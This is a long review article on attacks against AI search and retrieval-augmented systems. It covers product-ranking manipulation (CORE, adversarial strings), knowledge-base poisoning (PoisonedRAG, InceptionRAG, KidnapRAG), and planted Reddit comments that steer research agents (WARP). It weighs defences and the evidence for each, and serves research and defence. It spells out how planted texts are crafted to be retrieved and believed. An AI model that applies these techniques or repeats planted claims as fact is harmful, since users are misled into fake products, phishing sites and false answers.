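The formula counts words regardless of their meaning. When ChatGPT linked to Thomas Germain's hot-dog page but called his title misinformation, the page gained visibility even though his claim lost credibility. A page can also score poorly even when one short sentence from it determines an answer's conclusion. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing a source from using it. ChatGPT gave an average of 6.9 citations per answer and Perplexity 16.4, but an answer with fewer citations may rely more heavily on each.

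The visibility score in the GEO paper cannot distinguish a better-documented page from a fabricated one. In one example, the rewriting model edited a page about robots at work, adding that robot use had risen by a "staggering" 70% over the past decade. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The example gives no source for the 70% figure, and the method did not require one. A genuine statistic would presumably have raised visibility as much.

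Martinez proposes four tests for distinguishing honest optimization from manipulation. The rewrite must preserve the facts and their qualifications. Any statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The page must inform its readers and contain no hidden commands to the AI. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. Adding a real quotation with its source passes all four tests. The invented reviews of the Apollo-9 wristband fail the second, even though they sounded natural.

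These tests depend on the content and the publisher's conduct, so they catch fabrication that a check of writing style would miss. Fairness is the hardest to judge, because a page can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the product that beat the one it promotes.

### From more space to first place

Other researchers tried to control which product an AI recommends first. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) invented ten coffee machines, gave their descriptions to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and asked it for an affordable one. They promoted the $199 ColdBrew Master, which the model almost never recommended, and the $89 QuickBrew Express, which usually came second.

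They used a program to build a string of text by trial and error, then added the string to the target's description. The program starts with a row of placeholders and repeatedly replaces one piece at a time, using the model's internal calculations to find replacements that make an answer beginning with the target's name more likely. The finished string looks like gibberish to a person. After 100 rounds, the ColdBrew Master was the top recommendation, although the catalogue included a $29 machine.

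The string's effect depended on the order of the products in the catalogue. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products over 200 trials, the string improved the ColdBrew Master's rank in about 40% of trials and made no difference in about 60%. It lowered the QuickBrew Express's rank about as often as it raised it. Strings that the program developed on shuffled catalogues worked much more reliably.

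This demonstration used one shopping request and ten made-up products, and it required access to the model's internals, which the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini do not provide. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement with a method called CORE, which only involves sending the model a list of products and seeing how it ranks them.

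CORE uses a language model to draft an argument for ranking the target product first, then adds the draft to that product's description. The model under attack ranks the products, and CORE revises the draft until the ranking is close enough to the desired one. The draft may be written as a shopper's reasoning or as a customer review. A third version, closer to Kumar and Lakkaraju's, builds a string of gibberish using a small open model as a stand-in for the model under attack.

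Jin and colleagues tested CORE on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. They chose 200 products in each of 15 categories and collected the top ten results that Amazon's search returned for each. The target was always the last of the ten. Without added text it never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the order they received. With the most effective kind of text, the averages were:

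- 91.4% of targets in the top five
- 86.6% in the top three
- 80.3% in first place

Gibberish worked less well than review-style text. In the beauty category, it made the target GPT-4o's first choice in 37% of trials, compared with 85% for the reviews. Jin and colleagues also measured how unpredictable each text was for an older language model. Ordinary descriptions scored about 30, the reviews only slightly higher, and gibberish between 1,000 and 2,000. A filter for unnatural text would therefore stop the gibberish but let most of the reviews through. The reviews fail Martinez's test of verifiable evidence because they describe purchases and product comparisons that nobody made.

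The 80.3% is a success rate for reordering a list. As Martinez notes, the target was already among the ten products, and CORE had no influence over whether a search would find it. CORE also tuned its text using the target model's rankings of those ten products, but a seller on the live web cannot keep the competing products fixed. The results still show that a low search ranking gives little protection once the model reads the planted text.

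### The original methods on newer systems

Researchers who retested the 2023 rewriting methods have generally found smaller benefits. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested most of them, along with two new ones, on more than 1,900 queries about retail products, video games, books, news, debates and general web questions. They measured how early the answer cited the rewritten page. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. All three used the new methods for product recommendations. Adding statistics moved pages down by an average of 0.8 places in debates. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain.

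A page's position among the texts given to the model mattered far more than how the page was rewritten. Moving a retail product to the front of those texts raised its place in the answer by 2.77 positions on average, while the best rewrite raised it by 0.36. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more competing pages adopted the same method.

Puerto and colleagues think their results differ from the GEO paper's mainly because the two teams measured different things. This is plausible, since in the two-source example B's visibility rose by a quarter while the answer still cited it after A. The original methods may well have gotten pages more words in the answer without getting them cited earlier.

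Newer methods learn which edits suit a particular AI system instead of applying the same edits for every system. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) derives editing rules from each system's behaviour and reports consistent gains over the older methods. In *From Experience to Skill*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared the nine original methods with a team of AI agents that plans, edits and scores revisions and remembers which ones worked. The agents did substantially better on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

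A new method's measured advantage over older ones can depend on the judge. *Think Before Writing* (2026) proposes a new method and uses AI judges to score the quality of the output. The method led the best older one by 4.26 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, but by only 0.53 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was.

Most of these experiments still give the rewritten page directly to the model. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made rewritten pages compete with other pages in a search. They built a search system over 171,003 web pages, rewrote pages that had reached the final answer stage, and ran the same searches again. Martinez reports that rewriting only the body text reduced the pages' presence in the top 20 results by about 9%, in the top ten after a second round of ranking by 16%, and in the final citations by 6%. Optimizing titles, headings and page descriptions as well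 helped limit these losses.

This test is probably biased against rewriting, for two reasons. The search had already returned every page, so a page's presence in the results could only stay the same or fall. The first stage of the search also matched exact words, so a rewrite that replaced a page's vocabulary could lose matches even if it kept the meaning.

The largest of these studies of live systems is *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026). Between June and September 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about home internet in the US daily, and collected 396,188 citations. They studied features that consultants now recommend, such as FAQ sections, summary boxes and author names, rather than the nine original methods.

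Pages with an FAQ section had 18.1% more citations, but popular websites use more FAQ sections. Among pages of the same website, those with an FAQ section had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the other recommended features made a significant difference either.

One property did hold up, in that pages whose text closely matched the users' questions received more citations, apparently because ChatGPT's search favours pages similar in meaning to its own queries. Differences in which pages the search returned explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the pages' own properties explained 2.8%. ChatGPT also included brands it already knew in its searches, which gave them an advantage that an invented product would not have.

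These results are associations from small models that Chen and Koudas accessed through developer interfaces, and a result for one version of a product may not hold for another. Perplexity, for example, cited nothing in 96% of its answers in their tests, although *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* had counted about 16 citations per answer.

If retrieval matters most, a planter might gain more by publishing more pages than by polishing one. Liu and colleagues tested this by publishing between one and 20 articles about each of six invented topics on Sohu, a Chinese platform. Across the ten AI search tools, the topic with one article received 24 citations and the topic with 20 received 128, about five times as many. Differences between the topics may account for some of the increase. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles.

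The experiments give good evidence that text given to a model can change its answer, but much weaker evidence that rewriting a page helps a search find it. None of the 45 studies that Martinez reviewed showed an effect on retrieval that lasted and held across platforms.

### Phishing pages in chatbot answers

Even an unreliable method may be enough for criminals if it affects a small share of a very large number of answers. In June 2026 Netcraft, a company that sells protection against online fraud, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to find the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that roughly 50 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a malicious link. Of all 20,706 links, 0.28% were malicious. Perplexity returned the most malicious links.

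In one case, the first link in a Copilot answer led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. In another, an AI search recommended a fake shop as the official website of the American retailer Kohl's. Anyone who typed a password into either site would have given it to a thief.

In 2025, Netcraft found that 34% of the websites in the models' answers did not belong to the brand in question. Most of these were unclaimed or inactive addresses that the models had made up, and an attacker could have registered one and waited for visitors. By 2026, the wrong links led to working sites that attackers already controlled, and Netcraft thinks the models increasingly take these links from current web pages.

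It is less clear whether the attackers designed those pages for AI. Netcraft presents the results as a sign that GEO is open to abuse, but it counted malicious links and did not test why the chatbots returned them. Ordinary search spam or a convincing web address could explain some of them. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* gives separate evidence that criminals are trying to target AI. It describes more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a site for hosting software manuals, as part of a shift towards content aimed at chatbots.

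Netcraft cites another Fudan University study, in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks, while techniques built for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers.

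## Poisoned knowledge bases

Most experiments on generative engine optimization gave the rewritten page directly to the model. Researchers who attack retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) face a harder task, because their text must first be retrieved from among millions of others. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, described the founding attack of this kind. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, adds a few short texts to the collection and waits for someone to ask the question. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model that answers from it.

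### A text in two parts

To work, a planted text must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever (the program that picks passages) returns the text for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when it reads the text. These can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to find but contains no answer. Adding a convincing false statement supplies the answer, but the text may then not resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it.

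Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts, one to make the model give a false answer and one to get the text retrieved. For the first part, they had GPT-4 write a false passage of about 30 words, then checked that a model reading only that passage gave the false answer. If it did not, GPT-4 tried again, and about two attempts were usually enough. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the passage says that Tim Cook has left Apple to do so. For the second part, they put the question itself in front of the passage. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can instead adjust this opening word by word to raise the text's similarity score, but this made little difference to the results.

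A toy calculation shows why adding the question helps. Suppose a company's assistant receives the question "Who approves refunds above $500?" and its retriever returns the two closest passages. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but these have two, and joining two texts is assumed to average their embeddings. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

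| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Refund policy (genuine) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 |
| Payments handbook (genuine) | (0.7, −0.71) | 0.70 |
| False passage alone | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |
| Question followed by false passage | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 |

The false passage alone ranks third in the search results, too low to reach the model. Putting the question at the start of the passage moves it to first place and pushes the handbook out of the results the model receives.

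In the experiments, on one set of questions, planting only the question produced the false answer 3% of the time, although the retriever always returned the planted question. Planting only the false passages succeeded 69% of the time, and combining them with the question raised the rate to 97%. Planting a command to give the false answer, without a supporting story, succeeded 62% of the time.

### Five texts among millions

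Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own collection of texts. They attacked 100 questions from each set and planted five texts per question. The success rates in the table are the share of questions that received the false answer. The first two are for PaLM 2, a Google model, and the last is for an agent that searches in several steps.

| Question set | Texts in the collection | Basic attack | Question reworded | Multi-step agent |
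|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 87% | 72% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages from Bing) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 79% | 52% |

The size of the collection gave little protection. Success rates stayed between 94% and 100% when the team planted the texts among 21 million Wikipedia passages. The retriever returned planted texts for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and none of those answers changed, so an owner who spot-checked the system would probably not notice the attack.

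However, the basic attack gives the attacker a large advantage. The team planted five passages and the retriever returned five, so almost everything the model read was false. When the retriever returned 50 passages, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high given that about nine in ten of the passages were genuine.

The team tried four defences. Retrieving more passages helped only a little, as did rewording the question before the search, as the table shows. A filter for duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently. A filter for unnatural language could not catch the planted texts without also flagging many genuine ones.

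Later attacks needed fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks achieved. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also uses a single document, containing endorsements from supposed authorities and a chain of reasoning that leads from the question to the false answer. This attack was more successful than PoisonedRAG even against a system that tells the model to explain which passages are useful, perhaps because the document gives the model reasons it can cite.

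### Letting each passage vote

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so a single planted text can affect how it reads the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and a program combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent ones without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the model's next-word predictions from each passage.

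Suppose the retriever returns ten passages and every planted text gives the same false answer. Each planted text displaces the lowest-ranked genuine passage, and only passages that contain an answer count as votes. The table lists votes for the true answer first, then votes for the false one.

| Planted texts among ten | Top six genuine passages contain the answer | Only the top three do |
|---|---|---|
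| 1 | 6–1 | 3–1 |
| 2 | 6–2 | 3–2 |
| 3 | 6–3 | 3–3 |
| 4 | 6–4 | 3–4 |
| 5 | 5–5 | 3–5 |
| 6 | 4–6 | 3–6 |

The vote gives the right answer while genuine passages containing that answer outnumber planted ones, but a tie does not guarantee it. An attacker may therefore need to plant far fewer than half of the results. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee et al., 2025) cites an estimate that about 70% of retrieved passages do not directly contain the answer. About three in ten do, as in the right-hand column, where three planted texts are enough to force a tie. If a genuine passage happens to support the false answer, two planted texts are enough.

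Because each planted text adds at most one vote, Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that no planted text could change the result, whatever it says. They count the votes of the genuine passages that would remain, and the winner is safe if its lead is larger than the number of planted texts. With one planted text among ten passages, RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to about 70% of multiple-choice questions and to between 26% and 38% of short-answer questions. With five, it guaranteed none. Attacks can still fail on questions without the guarantee. In a test with PoisonedRAG texts and questions about current events, RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 15% or less.

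RobustRAG depends on the search returning mostly genuine material. Xiang and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for the web, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. The assumption is less safe for obscure subjects, or when several planted sources support the same false claim.

### Filtering out texts that look alike

TrustRAG filters out planted texts by their similarity to one another. An attacker who writes several texts for the same question and answer tends to produce texts whose embeddings are closer together than those of genuine passages. TrustRAG splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes the suspiciously tight one. It also checks how many words the passages share, to avoid removing genuine passages that fall into the same cluster as a single planted text.

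The model then generates a passage from its training data that is relevant to the question and compares this with the remaining passages. It groups those that agree, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and selects whether to answer from the retrieved passages or from its training.

Zhou and colleagues tested the defences with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Natural Questions. They raised the poison rate from 20%, which meant a single planted text, to 100%. These are the attack's success rates:

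| Poison rate | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering works poorly against a single planted text because such a text has no near neighbours. RobustRAG, by contrast, gets steadily worse as the number of planted texts grows. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the collection before the search and adds a filter based on meaning.

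Much of TrustRAG's success probably comes from the model's memory. Even at a poison rate of 100%, TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly, and the planted passages can hardly have supplied those answers. Llama could answer 70% of the same questions without any documents. Memory would not help with a question such as who approves refunds at a particular company. Companies build knowledge bases largely for questions of that kind, so the tests do not show how well TrustRAG would protect those knowledge bases.

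### Scoring the source

A system can also weigh passages by who wrote them. *AuthRank* (2025) does this for reports about hackers and their methods. It gives a source more authority when other documents in the collection support it, so a false report on an unknown blog gets a low score. The method resembles Google's PageRank, which gives a web page more weight when important pages link to it.

AuthRank may suppress a real discovery by a new author, and its developers did not measure how often it suppresses good reports. They also assumed that attackers would not manipulate the scoring system, although someone could impersonate a trusted author or build up a false reputation. Luo and colleagues add that such scores offer little protection against attackers who edit pages on trusted sites, for example by posting forum comments.

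An apparently simpler approach is to let the language model judge authority itself. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tests this ability partly by comparing models' judgements of 10,000 web domains with the domains' PageRank scores. PageRank measures prominence, so a model could do well on this part without being able to tell whether a particular page on a prominent site is true.

### What changes outside the laboratory

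In PoisonedRAG, the attacker knows the question in advance, but real users word the same question in many ways, and a research agent writes its own queries. In the rewording test, at least 79% of attacks still succeeded, which suggests that wording alone matters little. But the reworded questions kept their meaning, and an agent that splits a broad request into smaller questions may never send a query close to the one the attacker prepared for.

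The attacker also needs write access. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. To poison a company's private collection, an attacker would usually need an insider or a way to slip text into material that the company imports. On the open web, the obstacle is getting a page ranked highly, because search engines rank pages by more than their similarity to the question.

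Most of these experiments also involve a single round of retrieval. PoisonedRAG succeeded less often against the multi-step agent, on 52% to 72% of questions. However, extra rounds can also help an attacker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that work as agents, points out that each further search is another chance to retrieve planted text. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) adds that manipulated results can affect when the agent stops searching.

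Luo and colleagues describe KidnapRAG, an attack that steers an agent's later queries. One planted document attracts the agent's first search, another leads it to change its query, and a third supplies false evidence for the new query. The third document need not be relevant to the user's original question. They also describe FORGE, in which planted documents steer the agent's later subtasks and the resulting error spreads into the final report.

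### A false answer that no document contains

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the exact question. They also split the false claim between two documents. In their example, the user asks who won the 2018 World Cup, which France won. One planted text says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other says that the same country won both competitions. Neither text says that Argentina won the World Cup, but a model that reads both may conclude that it did.

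The team planted these two texts to compete with eight genuine passages. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the false answer to 83% to 90% of questions, depending on the question set, compared with 32% to 76% for PoisonedRAG under the same conditions. When the researchers reworded each question in five ways, the retriever still returned both planted texts at least 99.8% of the time. This test covered only retrieval, so it does not show how often the model would have given the false answer.

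The split claim accounts for only part of the success. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also added endings to both texts, tuned to make the texts sound authoritative and to encourage the model to connect them. Without the endings, success fell to between 40% and 66%. The attacker could also try up to 25 variations per question on the target system. With one fixed pair of endings, success on MS-MARCO dropped from 83% to 22%. InceptionRAG therefore requires less knowledge of the question than PoisonedRAG but more access to the target system, which PoisonedRAG's attacker could not query.

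Filters that examine documents one at a time only partly stop this attack. On Natural Questions, five published filters reduced its success rate from 88% to between 29% and 72%. Larger models were more vulnerable. The attack succeeded 46% of the time against the small Llama 2 7B and 88% of the time against Gemini. The team attributes this to better reasoning, which is plausible, but the two models differ in much more than size.

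Voting works better because neither planted text contains the false answer on its own. The team tested a defence much like RobustRAG and found that it consistently reduced the attack's success. But it also made the system clearly worse at answering legitimate questions that require facts from two documents. Xiang and colleagues had left such questions to future work, suggesting that a system could break them into simpler ones and vote on each.

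### Evidence from outside the laboratory

There is far less evidence of real attacks on knowledge bases. The nearest case in this literature comes from Zhou and colleagues, who mention that ChatGPT retrieved compromised code from GitHub, a public site where programmers share software, which led to a loss of about $2,500. Their source is a single post on X, and the code did not come from a company's own collection. If the account is accurate, an AI contributed to a financial loss just by supplying text.

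The lack of known cases is weak evidence that companies are safe, because an attack that changes the answer to one question is hard to notice, and a company that does notice one has little reason to publicize it.

A better-documented example of a corrupted reference work did not involve AI. Between 2012 and 2022, an editor known as Zhemao wrote more than 200 interconnected articles on Chinese Wikipedia about invented events in medieval Russia. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts, some of them to fake support for her edits. Some of her references were also fake, including one to a Chinese translation of a real Russian history, when no such translation had been published. Other editors checked that articles had sources, but not whether obscure sources supported the text. They gave one of her articles "featured" status, and it was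 translated into English, Arabic and Russian.

The hoax came to light in June 2022, after the novelist Yifan became interested in her detailed account of a silver mine at Kashin. He noticed that the corresponding articles on Russian Wikipedia were much shorter or missing, and asked Russian speakers to check the references. The mine did not exist, although Kashin is a real town. Editors blocked her accounts and deleted most of her articles that month.

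Nobody appears to have tested a RAG system on these articles, but they would have been difficult for the defences above to catch. Zhemao had written most of the Chinese passages about the mine, so a vote among them would probably have favoured the fiction, and a score based on the site's reputation would have favoured it too. A model trained on Chinese Wikipedia might also have learned the hoax as fact.

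Deleting the articles did not remove them from copies people had already made. A company that built its knowledge base from Chinese Wikipedia in 2021 would have kept the material about the silver mine until it replaced its copy. Old copies can stay in use for a long time. The Wikipedia chatbot that Zou and colleagues attacked in their 2024 paper ran on a copy of the English edition from December 2018.

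## One comment in a forum thread

Unlike the attacker in PoisonedRAG, someone who plants text on the open web rarely knows the question in advance, and a new page has to compete for a place in the search results. Zhang and colleagues, three researchers at Cornell Tech, studied an attack that avoids both problems. They named it Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP) and published their first draft in May 2026. The attacker adds a sentence to a page that agents already read, such as a popular Reddit thread. The sentence only praises a product or service, as forum users often do, and contains no commands to the AI.

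### The same pages for differently worded questions

WARP works only if agents keep returning to the same pages however a user words the question. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a score called recurrence, which they calculate for one page and one cluster of related questions:

recurrence = questions in the cluster for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions in the cluster

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about whether a Roomba i3 or a Dyson V15 is the better vacuum cleaner, so the video's recurrence was 1. A page retrieved for only two of the questions would have a recurrence of 0.18. Recurrence measures the share of questions for which a page is retrieved, and a page with high recurrence may still rank low in the results or have no effect on the report.

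The team started with 230 questions on 199 topics where user-generated content (UGC) was likely to appear and manipulation could do harm. GPT-5.1 reworded each question ten times. These rewordings, along with variations such as different cities, produced 4,334 questions. The team drew 11 clusters from them, containing 176 questions on subjects such as cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, cryptocurrencies and dating apps for divorced men over 50. Three open-source agents then researched every question.

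| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pages per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| UGC share of retrieved pages | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| UGC pages that came up for at least two questions in a cluster | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Clusters with at least one such page | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated content (UGC) pages for each agent. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so a comment on one of those pages could reach users of both. But all three agents used the same search service, and the overlap might be smaller between agents that use different services.

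The clusters are narrower than the word "topic" suggests. Seven of the 11 each consist of one question in 11 wordings, and the largest, on Comcast, contains rewordings of three questions. The results are good evidence that an agent often retrieves some of the same pages when a question is reworded, but weaker evidence that one page could reach everyone interested in a subject like dating apps.

### Changing the search results instead of the web

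Posting false recommendations on Reddit could have misled real people, so the team built a simulation called GEOSTORM. The agent sends its queries to Serper, a service that returns Google results, and GEOSTORM intercepts the results before they reach the agent. If the results include the target page, GEOSTORM adds the planted text to that page's text. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini wrote a paragraph praising a made-up product or business, rewrote it to appeal to AI search and cut it to about 13 words. These included Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin; SilverPath, a dating app; CancelEase, a service for leaving Xfinity; and BananaCoin, a cryptocurrency. The agents normally see only a snippet of a Reddit page, because Reddit blocks them from opening it. The planted sentence therefore made up about a third of what they read from the page.

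The simulation favors the attacker in some ways. The team picked each target page using the agent's searches on the same questions, which an outsider can do with an open-source agent but not with a commercial one. GPT-4o-mini also saw 80% of a cluster's questions when it wrote the planted text. Most importantly, the planted sentence appeared in the snippet whenever the page came up. On the live web, the search engine chooses the extract and may well choose another part of the thread. The team also didn't test how long a comment would survive moderation or how soon a search engine would index it.

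GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, also wrote all the reports. A stronger model might be less likely to include an unknown restaurant, but this is hard to predict, since InceptionRAG worked better on the larger models in its test.

### How often the reports named the invention

These are the results when the team changed one page per cluster:

| | Exposure | Citation | Mention among exposed runs | Mention, all runs |
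|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs (for Co-STORM, 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%), because no report named an invention unless the agent had received the planted text.

Zhang and colleagues call exposure the bottleneck, which is true of Co-STORM's citations but not of its mentions. Co-STORM puts every snippet it receives into its notes, and it cited the target page in every run where the page came up. Its mention rate would have risen to 50.6% if the page had come up in every run, and to 60.6% if Co-STORM had instead named the invention every time it received the text. The same holds for the other two agents.

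The study's best-known figure, 38% to 51%, is the share of exposed runs whose reports mentioned the invention. The researchers' abstract instead presents it as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat it in that form. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invention and 34% to 61% cited the page. Harold Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, gave a more accurate summary on a podcast from Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, when he put the success rate at 20% to 40%. He added that each run cost about two cents, so an attacker could rehearse on many questions for a few hundred dollars.

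Changing three pages instead of one raised the overall mention rate to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink. The team also simulated an attacker who posts throughout one subreddit (a Reddit forum). STORM then named the invention in 51% of reports. OmniThink named it in only 20%, although it received planted text in 86% of runs. The researchers think OmniThink filters out much of the planted text when it selects passages for its report.

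The mentions varied in strength. One report listed BananaCoin among several newer coins after discussing Bitcoin and Ethereum, while another ranked SilverPath as the top choice. The study counts both as successes and doesn't report how often a mention was a top choice.

### Longer text, whole threads and different topics

On the Comcast questions, the team varied the length of the planted text. Co-STORM named CancelEase in 15% of exposed runs when the text had eight words, 72% when it had 13, and 100% when it had 21. STORM's rate rose from 43% to 89% over the same range, while OmniThink's stayed between 25% and 50%. These figures are noisy, since Co-STORM's rate was only 41% in the main experiment, which also used about 13 words on the Comcast questions.

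Some agents can read whole threads, so the team fetched threads from a Reddit archive and added about 130 words to the end of three per cluster. The planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agent received. Among exposed runs, Co-STORM named the invention in 52.5%, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the one-page snippet results and find only modest losses. The snippet test that also changed three pages is a closer match, and each agent's rate was 9 to 12 points lower here than in that test, even though the planted text was ten times as long. A long thread therefore dilutes a planted comment, but not by much. The end of the thread was also the worst position for the attacker, who might use fake votes to move a comment nearer the top.

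Exposure varied greatly between topics. STORM found 48 recurring UGC pages for the Comcast questions but only one for weight-loss supplements, where the researchers think official health sites dominate the results. After exposure, the agents also repeated some fake recommendations more often than others. STORM recommended the invented roadside-assistance company in every exposed run and BananaCoin in none. Co-STORM named the invented brunch spot in 89% of exposed runs and the invented rival to the two vacuum cleaners in 14%.

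The researchers suspect that language models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown towing service. The form of the question may also matter, since someone choosing between a Roomba and a Dyson has not asked for a third option. Most clusters contain only 11 questions, so a single report can change a cluster's rate by nine percentage points or more.

### Questions about untested supplements

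The team later ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements. Many of the questions were about peptides, short chains of amino acids that people buy for muscle repair or longevity, often without good evidence that they work. The planted text was a testimonial from a supposed user who claimed to feel better after switching to an invented compound.

Co-STORM received the testimonial in 99 runs (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10%). The mention rate among exposed runs was 46.5%, close to that in the main experiment, but exposure was about a third as high, probably because people had asked these questions independently and the questions varied more. The 10% figure is therefore a better guide than 31% to the effect one comment could have across a whole subject, though even that rate would benefit a company selling an unapproved drug.

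The team says these reports recommend the compound, but the test only checked whether they named it. In the published example, the report says that some users had switched to the compound for better energy and recovery. The report repeats the testimonial as a fact about what patients do, but doesn't advise the reader to take anything.

### From an anonymous comment to a cited finding

In the SilverPath example, one supposed Reddit user called SilverPath the top app for divorced men over 50. Co-STORM's report then described it as "highlighted as the top choice", with a numbered citation, in the same paragraph as a ranking from Forbes. The reader can't tell that the claim came from one anonymous person. This is citation laundering, and it can happen without an attacker. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because a search had returned an 11-year-old Reddit joke.

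OmniThink's report praised Sol Azteca's traditional recipes but cited the websites of two real Austin restaurants, Suerte and Matt's El Rancho. The thread with the planted text was third in its list of sources. *CiteShade* (2026) examines attacks that rely on this kind of mismatch, in which a planted source supplies the answer but the citation points to a more credible one. Most measures of citation quality test whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim came from that page. A system can therefore score well on citation accuracy while attributing planted claims to credible sources. *CiteShade* proposes a defence that looks for the source the answer actually came from, but an attacker who adapts to it can still beat it.

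The CancelEase reports show how an agent that only reads can contribute to a fraud. STORM's users read that some customers had turned to this service to leave Xfinity. If a criminal had set up a website under that name, customers might have given it their account details.

### Three kinds of defence

The simplest defence is to block user-generated content. The team removed eight platforms from Co-STORM's search results, including Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and Quora, and reran the 176 questions. This stops WARP on those platforms by definition. Co-STORM didn't search more to make up for the missing pages, and used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. An AI judge's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

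Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 points hardly supports this. They argue that the judge mainly rewards good writing and would not detect the loss of first-hand experience. That criticism is fair, but it leaves their claim untested. The loss is probably real for some questions. For example, former customers may know more about how hard a company makes it to cancel than appears on any official page. Measuring the loss would require people who know the subject to compare the two sets of reports.

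A blocklist also misses some sites. The sample reports cite Yelp and Xfinity's customer forum, where the public can also post, and neither is on the list of eight.

The second defence is to screen incoming text. Filters for unnatural language can catch the gibberish strings that some earlier attacks used, but WARP's text is fluent. The team compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary UGC snippets of similar length, using three measures of how predictable the wording was. The planted snippets were more predictable, because GPT-4o-mini writes more smoothly than most Reddit users. A filter that removed awkward text would therefore tend to discard genuine comments and keep planted ones. Removing the most predictable text instead would help little. Given one planted and one ordinary snippet, the best measure would correctly identify the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared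 with 50% for guessing.

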